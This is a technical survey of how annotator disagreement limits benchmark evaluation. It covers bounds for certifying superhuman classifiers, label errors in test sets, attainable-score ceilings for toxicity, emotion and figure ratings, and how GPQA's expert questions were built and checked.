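Both studies treat every label as if it came from a different person. But someone who is lenient about one comment is probably lenient about the next 19, so 20 labels from one annotator provide less information than 20 labels from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling annotators along with their labels. In one dataset, the same people labelled every comment in a batch of 20 social media comments for toxicity. Telling two models apart by accuracy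 took 2,500 labels when the simulation kept these batches together and 500 when it ignored them.

The best number of labels per item depended on the dataset and the measure. The figures below come from the toxicity comments and from 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. Each cell gives the best number of labels per item, followed by the total needed.

| Measure | Safety of conversations | Toxicity of comments |
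|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 40 (5,000 in total) | 1 (2,500 in total) |
| Average error in the label shares | 100 (1,000 in total) | 20 (1,000 in total) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 100 (1,000 in total) | 10 (1,000 in total) |

Pandita and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders consider collecting more labels per item. But some of these totals are too small to copy. A thousand labels at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, which can't represent the variety that a safety test should include. The two models in the simulation also differed a lot, because the worse one had 30% of its responses randomly altered. Telling more similar models apart would require more labels.

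For the toxicity comments, one label per item was best for comparing models by accuracy. But a benchmark built that way wouldn't measure how much annotators agree with each other, so nobody could tell how close the best model was to its ceiling.

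## SNLI and sentiment: a proposed proof that models beat the average annotator

A hundred labels per item show which answer is most common, but not whether it is right. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) try to establish from the annotators' labels alone whether a model that outscores them is also more accurate. They calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the average annotator's maximum, they certify the model as superhuman. They first posted the argument, with the same results, as a preprint in 2021.

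In this section, accuracy means agreement with the true labels, and the average annotator is one picked at random from the pool. The idea that a model can surpass the people it learned from predates language models. Xu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who reported in 1970 that a model trained to imitate experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts.

### An upper limit on people's accuracy

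Two annotators who both give the true label agree with each other, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Suppose also that annotators tend to be right on the same items, because some items are easier than others. They are then both right at least as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent:

agreement ≥ share of items on which both are right ≥ accuracy of A × accuracy of B

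If the two are equally accurate, the last term is the square of their accuracy, so their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement.

The annotators in the running example agree on 82% of items. The square root gives an upper limit of 90.6% on their accuracy, which is actually 90%. The limit is slightly too high because it treats the 1% of items on which both are wrong as if both were right. It is much too high for the annotators who judge toxicity mainly by swear words. They also agree on 82% of comments, but they are right on only 66%. Overestimating people's accuracy is safe if the aim is to show that a model is better.

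For a pool of *K* annotators whose average agreement over all pairs is *A*, Xu and colleagues give two versions of the bound:

smaller bound = √*A*

larger bound = √((1 + (*K* − 1)*A*) / *K*)

The larger bound also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. It holds even if some annotators are much better than others, whereas the smaller bound can fail. Suppose one annotator is always right on a yes-or-no task and another guesses. They agree on half the items, so the smaller bound is 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%. The larger bound is 87%. The two bounds converge as the number of annotators grows.

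A large and varied pool of people labelled SNLI and the sentiment data that Xu and colleagues analyse. This makes the smaller bound reasonable, and the assumption about annotators being right on the same items nearly certain to hold. If each label comes from a random member of the pool, and a share *p* of the pool is right on an item, two annotators are both right on it with probability *p*². The average of *p*² over all items is never below the square of the average *p*. The assumption is riskier for a small fixed team of specialists who each know different things.

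### A lower limit on the model's accuracy

The model's score is its agreement with the majority label. When the majority is right, a model that matches it is right too. When the majority is wrong, a model that matches it repeats the error. Let *w* be the share of items on which the majority is wrong. Of those items, let *r* be the share on which the model repeats the error and *c* the share on which it gives the true label. Then

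true accuracy = score − *w* × (*r* − *c*)

The proof's second and final assumption is that the model is right on these items at least as often as it repeats the error. Then *r* − *c* is zero or negative, so the model's true accuracy is at least its score. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. A random guesser is as likely to pick the true label as any particular wrong one.

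When both assumptions hold, the method avoids the mistake of comparing a model's score with raw agreement. In the example with a majority of three and independent mistakes, a model needs an accuracy of only 84% to score above raw agreement, but about 93% to score above the square-root bound of 90.6%. The method also fails to certify some models that are better than the annotators, such as one that is 91% accurate but scores only 88.7%.

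### Procedure and confidence score

To certify a model, Xu and colleagues calculate the human upper bound from the annotators' labels, then the model's agreement with the combined label. If the model's agreement exceeds the bound, they calculate how confident one can be that the difference isn't due to the particular test items.

They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. For a test with *N* items, the probability that a measured share is too high by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*Nt*²), and the same limit applies to a share that is too low. Xu and colleagues allow an error *t*ᵤ in the annotators' average agreement and an error *t*ₗ in the model's score. They choose the two so that the corrected bounds just meet:

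score − *t*ₗ = √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ)

confidence = 1 − e^(−2*Nt*ᵤ²) − e^(−2*Nt*ₗ²)

Here *U* is the human bound. On SNLI's 10,000 test items, the best model scores 0.919 and the smaller human bound is 0.879. One of the paper's two methods sets *t*ᵤ to half the gap, or 0.02, which leaves 0.029 for *t*ₗ. The first error then has a probability of at most 0.0003, and the second is far less likely, so the confidence score is 0.9997. The other method searches for the division that gives the highest confidence score, which is 0.9999.

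The score is a lower bound on confidence, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean there is a 38% chance that the model is no better than people. A negative score means only that the test is too small for the inequality to guarantee anything. The score accounts only for sampling error, so if either of the two assumptions is false, even a score of 0.9999 doesn't establish that the model is better.

### Counting colours and shapes

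To check the theory, Xu and colleagues needed tasks with known true labels. They generated 100 images for each of two tasks, with 20 to 40 objects per image, and asked ten crowdworkers which of three colours or which of five shapes was most common. There were no ties. The average annotator was right on 83.6% of the colour images and 54.2% of the shape images. Agreement between annotators was fair on colours (a kappa of 0.60) and poor on shapes (0.24).

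For each task, they also trained a weaker image-recognition model on 128 generated images and a stronger one on 512. The models located the objects, and a program counted them.

Annotators did tend to be right on the same images. When one annotator was right, another was right 85.0% of the time on colours and 58.6% on shapes, slightly above their overall accuracy. The second assumption held too. On colours, both models were right on every image that the majority got wrong. On shapes, the stronger model was right on 89.5% of those images and the weaker one on 57.9%.

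As expected, a model's score never exceeded its true accuracy, and it rose towards that accuracy as more annotators joined the vote. The stronger model passed both human bounds with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

This is a small test of the second assumption because it covers only the images that the majority got wrong. The percentages for shapes are consistent with 17 and 11 out of 19 such images, and there were probably fewer such images for colours, since the annotators were much better at those. The models also could not learn the annotators' mistakes, because they trained on generated images with recorded contents, whereas a model for a language benchmark usually trains on labels from people much like those who labelled the test.

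### Results on SNLI and film reviews

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published scores on SNLI, whose test pairs have five labels each, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. Three people rated each film-review sentence, and the reference label comes from their average rating. The treebank has a five-class version, from very negative to very positive, and a two-class version that leaves out neutral sentences. The agreement figures below are the squares of the smaller bounds.

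| | SNLI | Sentiment, two classes | Sentiment, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 | 1,821 | 2,210 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 77% | 88% | 44% |
| Smaller human bound | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Larger human bound | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Best model | 0.919 (SemBERT) | 0.971 (StructBERT) | 0.591 (a RoBERTa variant) |
| Its confidence score | 0.9997 to 0.9999 | 0.47 to 0.62 | not certified |
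| Another pretrained model | 0.899 (OpenAI's first GPT) | 0.949 (BERT) | 0.555 (BERT) |
| Its confidence score | 0.85 to 0.93 | below 0 | not certified |

SemBERT and StructBERT, both variants of BERT, exceed even the larger human bound. The result for StructBERT is much less certain, mainly because the two-class sentiment test has fewer than a fifth as many items as SNLI.

The five-class result shows how much the square root matters. The best model scores 15 points above the agreement between annotators, which would be impossible by the old rule, but seven points below the smaller human bound. This gap doesn't prove that people are better, because their true accuracy may be well below the bound and the model's may be above its score. Three annotators also make a poor reference for five classes, and Xu and colleagues recommend having more annotators than classes.

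Two details of the calculation favour the models. The 10,000 SNLI test items used for the human figure seem to include the roughly 2% without a majority label. The published model scores exclude those items. Excluding them from the human figure too would raise the smaller bound to about 0.886, still below SemBERT's score. More importantly, Xu and colleagues prove their confidence formula for the larger bound but calculate their confidence scores with the smaller one. With the larger bound, SemBERT's best confidence score would be about 0.71 and StructBERT's would be negative. The smaller bound is defensible for labels from a random pool, but the near-certainty that models beat the average annotator on SNLI depends on it.

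The certificate also compares the model only with the average annotator, so a model can be certified as superhuman without being better than a majority vote of five people. On the two-class sentiment task in GLUE, the majority vote of Nangia and Bowman's five crowdworkers matched 97.8% of the reference labels, slightly more than StructBERT's 97.1%. The difference could be chance, since the crowdworkers labelled only 500 items.

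### When the majority is wrong

The second assumption can fail badly even when the first one holds. For example, a yes-or-no task might have a very large panel of annotators, all of whom are right on 80% of the items. On the other 20%, each annotator is wrong with probability 0.6, independently of the others, perhaps because these items mislead most people.

Each annotator is right on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88% of items. Two annotators agree on all the easy items and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, so they agree on 90.4% of items overall. The human bound is the square root of 0.904, or 95.1%. On the hard items, the majority of a very large panel is almost always wrong.

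| | Score against the majority | True accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator | 92% | 88% | – |
| A model that copies the majority | 100% | 80% | yes |
| A model that is always right | 80% | 100% | no |

The method certifies the worst of the three and rejects the perfect one. The lower bound for the model fails because the copying model repeats all the majority's errors. The human bound holds, since the annotators' accuracy of 88% is well below it. A held-out annotator score also gives the wrong ranking, placing the copying model eight points ahead of the annotator.

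More annotators would not help here. With five annotators, the majority is right on about a third of the hard items, and a model that always gives the popular wrong answer scores 93.7%, too low for a certificate. With 25 annotators, the same model scores 96.9% and passes. More labels remove random mistakes from the reference but make a shared mistake almost certain to become the majority label.

Even with only five annotators, a model can exceed the human bound while being less accurate than the average annotator. Suppose each annotator is wrong on the hard items with probability 0.7. The annotators are then right on 86% of all items, and the smaller human bound is 95.7%. The model that always gives the popular answer scores 96.7% but is right on only 80% of items.

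The formula for true accuracy also shows how much a model's score can overstate its true accuracy if the assumption is false. In the worst case, the model repeats every error in the majority labels, and its true accuracy is its score minus *w*, the share of those labels that are wrong. SemBERT scores four points above the smaller human bound on SNLI, so it is more accurate than the average annotator if no more than 4% of the majority labels are wrong, however it labels those items. In the counterexample, 20% of the majority labels are wrong.

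ChaosNLI allows a rough check, although it covers SNLI's development set rather than its test set. Nie and colleagues' new majorities would overturn about 4% of the labels, which is very close to the limit. On those pairs, RoBERTa's predictions matched the new label more often than the old one, as the second assumption requires. So if the majority of a hundred people is always right, the certificate for SNLI is probably sound. The same check gives the opposite result on MNLI, because the models' predictions matched the old labels more often.

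But a hundred crowdworkers can make the same mistake, as the counterexample shows. The theory also covers only tasks where each item has a single answer, which isn't true of every SNLI pair.

### Training on the annotators' labels

Random guessing satisfies the second assumption, but a trained model may not. Suppose the people who labelled the test in the counterexample also labelled the training set. About 60% of the training labels on hard items are then wrong. A model that can recognise hard items matches the most labels by giving the wrong answer on all of them. Better training makes it repeat this error more reliably, which raises its test score.

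Developers fine-tuned SemBERT and StructBERT on the benchmarks' own training examples, so the models could have learned any habits that the annotators shared.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a direct test. It used four datasets that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another, with 160 test examples from each. Two of the researchers rechecked every example on which language models disagreed with the original label, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They changed 84 of the 640 labels, or 13%. For example, the original label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a text that calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

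| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the original labels | 76% | 73% |
| DeBERTa with earlier training on inference datasets | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-4, without training examples | 73% | 83% |

With only two possible labels, a model that doesn't repeat a labeling error must be right. DeBERTa's three-point drop on the corrected labels therefore implies that it repeated about six in ten of the wrong ones, so the second assumption fails for DeBERTa. The version first trained on inference data repeated about half of the errors, and GPT-4 repeated only about one in ten. DeBERTa scored three points higher than GPT-4 on the original labels and ten points lower on the corrected ones.

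Nahum and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned DeBERTa model learned a skewed label distribution. Among the corrected examples, 58% are actually consistent, but the model labeled only 36% consistent, almost the same share as on the other examples.

GPT-4's result is inflated, though, because GPT-4 was one of the language models whose disagreement with the original labels triggered a recheck. Any error these models shared with the original annotators therefore stayed in the corrected labels.

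Stronger models don't necessarily repeat fewer labelling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers settled on a different label for 1,428 of the 50,000 photographs. Using the new labels hardly changed the models' overall ranking. On the relabelled photographs alone, however, the large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first.

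Part of that reversal is automatic, since a model that matches the old label on a photograph can't also match the new one. Even so, the models that scored best on the old labels repeated the most errors. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Large models may fit the errors in the training labels more closely, or developers may have made design choices that happened to raise scores on flawed test labels.

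The lower bound seems more likely to hold when the model is much more capable than whoever labelled its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. In many cases, it agreed with the weaker model noticeably more often than the weaker model was right, so it must have repeated some of the weaker model's errors. Otherwise, it could have agreed only where the weaker model was right. Agreement fell as the gap in ability between the two models grew. Repeating some errors isn't enough to break the lower bound, which would fail only if the strong model agreed with the weaker one more often than it was itself right.

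### Checking with true labels

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for every task, for instance if annotators collude. They advise users of the method to collect a few true labels where possible and test the assumptions on them.

A small number of true labels may not be enough to test the second assumption. If 4% of the majority labels are wrong, 250 randomly chosen items will include only about ten on which the majority is wrong, too few to compare *r* and *c* reliably. Finding fifty such items would take about 1,250 true labels. With that many, researchers could measure the accuracy of the model and the annotators directly on the same items, without either bound. A smaller sample can still help estimate *w*, which limits how far the model's true accuracy can fall below its score.

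Testing the second assumption requires asking experts about some items on which the model and the majority agree, because any error the model repeats from the majority will be among them. Asking only about items on which the two disagree, much as Nahum and colleagues did, is cheaper but misses these shared errors.

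## Toxicity, emotion and figure ratings: computing the highest attainable score

Nobody can look up the true label for an offensive joke, whereas experts can check which colour is most common in an image. For tasks without a checkable answer, researchers have tried to compute the highest score any model could reach, given how much people disagree. That score depends on how annotators split on each item. ChaosNLI has a hundred labels per item from which to estimate the split, but most datasets have only a few, and some of those are mistakes that the annotator would not repeat.

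### Toxicity: separating opinions from slips

A platform has to keep or remove each comment, and some users will disagree with either decision. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore measure what share of people would agree with a model's decision. They score the model against each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

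Their main example is a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, in which four to ten annotators judged whether each of 1.8 million comments was toxic. The method has four steps:

- **Measure how often annotators contradict themselves.** The dataset has 100,696 repeat labels. Gordon and colleagues group comments by the share of annotators who called them toxic. In the group from 55% to 60%, annotators changed their answer 29.1% of the time.
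- **Turn this into a slip rate.** If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *f* each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Setting this to 0.291 gives *f* = 0.176.
- **Estimate the stable opinions.** If a share *s* of annotators really consider a comment toxic, the observed share is *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f*. So *s* = (observed share − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). If six out of ten annotators said "toxic", *s* is 65%.
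- **Score the model against individuals.** Gordon and colleagues draw ten new labels per comment in the estimated proportions and compare the model's answer with each one.

(Their worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic for the six-to-four comment, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

The limit for each task is the score of an oracle that always gives the majority label. This oracle would be perfect on an ordinary test. The toxicity scores below are ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The other scores are accuracies.

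| Task | Ordinary test | Against individual labels | Against estimated stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Word sense disambiguation | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Gordon and colleagues summarise the toxicity result as a fall from 0.95, the best published model's score, to 0.73, the oracle's score. They also trained a real model, using a popular design from Jigsaw's competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.827 to 0.499, while its precision hardly changed.

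The trained model's ROC AUC of 0.726 is close to the oracle's 0.734, but a model could score higher than the oracle. Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, because ROC AUC measures ranking. If 10% of people consider one comment toxic and 40% consider another toxic, the oracle labels both "not toxic" and ranks them equally. A model with graded scores can increase its ROC AUC by ranking the second above the first. The oracle's score doesn't limit recall either, and the trained model's 0.499 is already slightly above the oracle's 0.494.

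Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, taking that annotator's most common answer as their stable opinion. The adjustment moved the oracle's accuracy 27% of the way from the unadjusted result to the one based on these opinions, and its ROC AUC 36% of the way, so most of the error remained.

The method also assumes that people's opinions are stable. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier ratings. If both rounds had measured fixed opinions with equal and independent error, the correlation between the two annotators could be at most 0.49 under the correction for attenuation. Either they were much more careful the second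 time or their opinions had moved closer together, and in both cases a slip rate calculated from the two rounds would be inaccurate.

Even a stable opinion may be weak. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who hesitates between two labels might accept either, yet the model gets credit for only one.

### Foley's simulated annotators

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, had earlier used simulation to study what scores a dataset could support. Annotators had rated 343 web pages for how controversial their topics were. Foley simulated a person by drawing one of each page's real labels at random, then scored these simulated people as if they were a system. He argues that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset.

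The best published system, which Foley had helped to build, had a ROC AUC of 0.856. The simulated human had a median ROC AUC of 0.852 over 10,000 runs when scored against a second randomly drawn label. Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted and that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels.

That conclusion depends partly on the choice of simulation. Earlier work had used the average of a page's labels as the reference. Against that average, the simulated human's median was 0.890, and 95% of runs scored above 0.862, so the published system was still behind. This simulated human also had an advantage, because the label it drew was included in the average.

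A model can outscore a simulated annotator without learning any noise. In the earlier example where annotators split 60–30–10, the simulated annotator scores 46% and the highest attainable score is 60%. Foley makes a stronger practical point, that the dataset can't reliably separate two good systems because, with 343 pages, the middle 90% of simulated scores spans five to ten points in most of the simulations.

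### Emotion: how much error nobody can avoid

GoEmotions is a dataset of 57,828 texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", with an average of only 3.4 annotators per text. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much of a classifier's error on GoEmotions comes from annotator disagreement that no model could predict.

The study uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. If the label is still uncertain after one has read the text, nobody can always guess it, and more uncertainty means more wrong guesses. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is zero if all annotators would choose the same label and one if they would split evenly between two. For a predictor that is wrong with probability *e* on a task with *K* labels,

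entropy ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* × log₂(*K* − 1)

Suppose someone knows the predictor's guess and wants to know the label. Learning whether the guess was wrong takes *h*(*e*) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*. If the guess was wrong, learning which of the other *K* − 1 labels is right takes at most log₂(*K* − 1) more bits. If *e* is too small, these two amounts can't add up to the uncertainty in the labels.

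The 60–30–10 item has an entropy of 1.30 bits. With three labels, Fano's inequality then requires an error of at least 35.6%, which limits accuracy to 64.4%. The exact ceiling is 60%, the share of the most common label. Fano's limit is looser because it uses only the total uncertainty. Inoshita therefore uses the exact ceiling for the main results, although the paper's title mentions Fano bounds. The Fano limit serves as a separate check and as a link to tests that score a model's probabilities.

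The harder problem is that three labels give very little information about how a large pool of annotators would split. If a text would divide the pool 60–40, the larger side among three annotators gets either two or three votes, and its average share is 76%. With five annotators, the average is 70%. A ceiling based on observed shares is therefore too high. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes that such an estimate is asymptotically unbiased, so its bias disappears only as the number of labels grows.

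Small samples also explain why Inoshita splits each text's annotators into two groups. A program that looked up a text's three labels and gave the most common one would match 76% of those labels but, on average, at most 60% of new ones, because its answer would depend on who happened to label the text. Inoshita therefore uses one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the classifier. If the number of annotators is odd, the extra one goes to the first group, so a text with three labels has two for the ceiling and one for the score.

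Inoshita compares three ways to estimate the split among annotators. The simplest takes the observed shares at face value. Another, empirical Bayes, uses the patterns of agreement across all the texts to adjust each one. The third, known as NSB after its inventors, corrects the entropy for small samples and tends to overshoot. With the emotions merged into seven categories and all the labels in use, the results are:

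| Estimate | Unavoidable error | Attainable ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Empirical Bayes | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| NSB | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The main classifier, RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions, had an accuracy of 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first estimate of the highest attainable score and slightly above the last.

Inoshita also tries to remove annotators' slips from the estimate. Doing this with the observed shares from the estimating group gives the lowest estimate of unavoidable error, 15.0%, which is 39% of the classifier's total error. Across all reasonable settings, that proportion ranges from about 34% to 100%, so Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

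Three other fine-tuned classifiers had accuracies between 58.1% and 61.8%, and the larger of them did no better than the small ones. Inoshita takes this as a sign that larger models won't exceed the ceiling. This is weak evidence, because similar models trained on the same labels may level off at the same accuracy for other reasons. The only general language model tested, GPT-4o mini with eight examples in the prompt, scored 47.4%, which is little evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would perform.

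The study also gives a minimum error for each emotion, from 0.3% for grief to 21.8% for neutral, as a guide to which emotions are hard to predict. But annotators used the label "grief" only about 0.3% of the time. A classifier that never detects grief would achieve that minimum error, so the low figure mostly reflects how rare the label is.

### Why a score above the ceiling raises an alarm

When a classifier beats the estimated ceiling by more than the sampling error, Inoshita treats the result as a warning and never as superhuman performance. The warning has three possible causes: the ceiling was set too low, the test labels leaked to the classifier, or the ceiling and the score used different protocols.

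By definition, a better understanding of emotion can't take a classifier past a correctly computed ceiling. It is easy to mismatch protocols by accident, for instance by scoring a classifier against the majority label of five annotators and comparing the result with the ceiling for a single annotator's labels. On the 60–30–10 items, those two ceilings are 15 points apart.

The main GoEmotions classifier scored 0.1 to 1.3 points above the highest estimates of the ceiling, most likely because those estimates were too low. In simulations with three labels per text, NSB overstated the unavoidable error by 6.4 points.

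A model can still match new annotators better than people do without setting off the alarm, as long as it stays below the ceiling.

*TamilEOT* (2026) interprets scores in a similar way for a task that does have true labels, detecting whether a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished their turn. An estimated 97.1% of the test labels are right, so an accuracy much above that would mean that a model had learned the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.1%, far too low for this to matter. The 97.1% estimate is based on one person's judgements of 197 clips, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong.

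### Figure ratings: 71.5% and 93.4%

Ratings on a scale again raise the problem of comparing different human and model measurements. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had at least three people rate each of 1,200 figures from computer science papers. The raters scored each figure from 1 to 10 for clarity, layout, fit with its caption, fit with the text that cites it and the risk of misleading readers. The overall score is the average of the criteria that apply.

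Two raters' overall scores were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The best system used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the image and the text separately before combining the results. Its scores were within one point of the mean rating 93.4% of the time.

Deng and colleagues warn that these percentages measure different things. The 71.5% comes from comparing two individuals, while the 93.4% comes from comparing the model with a mean, which is less noisy. For example, one caption named the system in a diagram but none of its parts, and the three raters scored how well it fit the figure as 8, 8 and 5. A model that answered 7 would match the mean exactly, although two of the three pairs of raters are three points apart.

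If raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 71.5% implies that each rater's error has a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. The table below gives rough estimates of the scores that a new rater and a perfect predictor of the average opinion would then get. Deng and colleagues measured the other three figures.

| Comparison | Within one point |
|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 71.5% |
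| A new rater with the mean of three others (calculated) | about 81% |
| The same answer, 8.13, for every figure, with the mean | 87.9% |
| The best system with the mean | 93.4% |
| A perfect predictor with the mean of three (calculated) | about 99% |

In the third row, a program that never looks at a figure and always answers 8.13 would score higher than a new rater. Average error gives the same ranking. Raters were off by 0.70 points on average from the mean of the other raters, the constant answer was off by 0.565 from the mean of all of them, and the best system was off by 0.418. The raters were compared with a slightly noisier reference, but correcting for that would still leave their average error at about 0.66.

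This happens because published figures are mostly good and their ratings cluster around 8. A rater who can tell good figures from bad ones but is a little strict loses points on every figure, while a constant prediction loses few on any. So a held-out annotator score can also mislead when the measure barely rewards telling items apart. Rank correlation does reward that, and a constant prediction has no rank correlation because it doesn't rank the figures. The best system reached 0.598 against the mean rating. Deng and colleagues don't report a rank correlation for human raters, so their results don't establish whether the system ranks figures better than a person does.

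They are especially cautious about caption fit, where two raters were within one point of each other only 52.5% of the time. A caption that leaves out a key measure or the groups being compared can score at most 6, but raters disagree about when something essential is missing. Caption scores differed by at least three points on 649 figures, and for 435 of these the raters' comments mention omissions but no mismatch. A model that scores captions about midway between the two raters' standards will be close to their mean, even if it checks captions no better than either rater.

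*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) provides a fairer comparison for another kind of image rating. On 168 images, a model's ratings correlated at 0.698 with the mean of four annotators, while each annotator correlated with the mean of the other three at between 0.587 and 0.657. The model's reference included one more annotator, but by the formula for averaged ratings this would raise the correlation by only about 0.02. The model therefore seems slightly ahead, though with so few images its lead over the best annotator could be chance.

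### What the methods assume, and what too few labels do

| Method | Main assumption about annotators | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Foley's simulation | A new person would vary as the recorded labels do | Several per item, or enough overall to learn which labels people confuse |
| Disagreement deconvolution | Each person has a stable opinion and departs from it at random | Several per item, plus repeat labels by the same people |
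| Inoshita's ceiling | New annotators come from the same pool, and texts share patterns of agreement | At least two to allow a split; three to five leave a wide range |
| SciFigQual-Bench | None for its reported percentages | At least two for pairs; it has three or more |

Repeat labels are the hardest requirement to meet. Gordon and colleagues recommend at least ten groups of items, each with a hundred items that have two or more repeats. Three of their five datasets had no repeat labels, so they trained a program to predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and treated its errors as slips. On the adult-content task, which allowed both methods, repeats gave a slip rate of 5.4% and a ceiling of 79.5%, while the program gave a slip rate of 22.6% and a ceiling of 83.5%. The credibility ceiling of 62.6% depends entirely on the program and on only 50 articles, so it is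 much less certain than it looks.

Their oracle also has the problem that Inoshita's split is meant to avoid. It gives each item the majority label from the observed annotations and is then scored against those same annotations. This hardly matters with 50 annotators per photograph, but with only a handful per comment or web page, it makes the estimated limit on accuracy too high. Still, Gordon and colleagues point out that a pilot of about a thousand items may be enough to estimate the oracle's score, long before there is enough data to train a good model. A team could learn early that people disagree too much for any single decision to satisfy most of them.

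Attempts to separate slips from real differences of opinion can go wrong too. In a simulation with as few labels per text as GoEmotions has, Inoshita estimated that 37.5% of labels were noise when the true figure was 21.2%. The estimate of unavoidable error was then 21.6% instead of 37.3%, so a model already at its limit would have seemed to have plenty of room to improve. Distinguishing slips from real differences of opinion required about 15 labels per text. Empirical Bayes did much better in another simulation, with almost no bias at three labels per text, but the simulated texts followed the kind of pattern the method assumes. Even then, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time.

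The highest attainable score also depends on how many people rated each item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates the highest correlation a model could reach with people's ratings of how safe a street looks. The limit is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image, which gives a limit of 0.74, and its model reached 0.26. Using the single-rating limit would have made the model seem much closer to the maximum, at about 70% of the limit instead of 35%.

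More labels per item also reduce the uncertainty about the highest attainable score. Inoshita's lowest and highest estimates are about 13 points apart for the seven GoEmotions categories and about 5 points apart for BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with 8.5 labels per text. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of labels may not explain the whole difference. But a benchmark builder who wants to know whether a two-point gain is still possible will need more than three labels per item.

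## GPQA: scores above expert agreement on science questions

People can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without anyone being wrong, but a question about quantum physics normally has one right answer, so if two physicists disagree, at least one of them is wrong. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a benchmark of such questions that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. On its hardest subset, experts with PhDs score about 70%, while the best models of 2026 score about 96%.

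### How experts wrote and checked the questions

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option multiple-choice questions. Two other experts in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer could revise the question once, after the first expert's comments. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with unrestricted web access. They spent over half an hour per question on average and were right only 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

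In a blog post hosted by NYU, one of GPQA's creators explains how the team checked that the questions had objective answers. Before any filtering, experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% could come from faulty questions or experts' mistakes, so the team read all the experts' comments. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

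The second figure is the experts' accuracy after discounting sound questions that they admitted getting wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) incorrectly describes the discounted questions as ones that the experts identified as flawed.

The 74% figure also only approximates the share of sound questions. Experts can lower it by getting a good question wrong without noticing, or raise it by making the same mistake as the question's writer. The experts may also have rushed, since the creator's rough cost breakdown allows them 15 minutes per question. The project cost about $120,000 and experts earned almost $100 an hour, so giving them more time would have been expensive.

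### The Diamond subset

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if two experts chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

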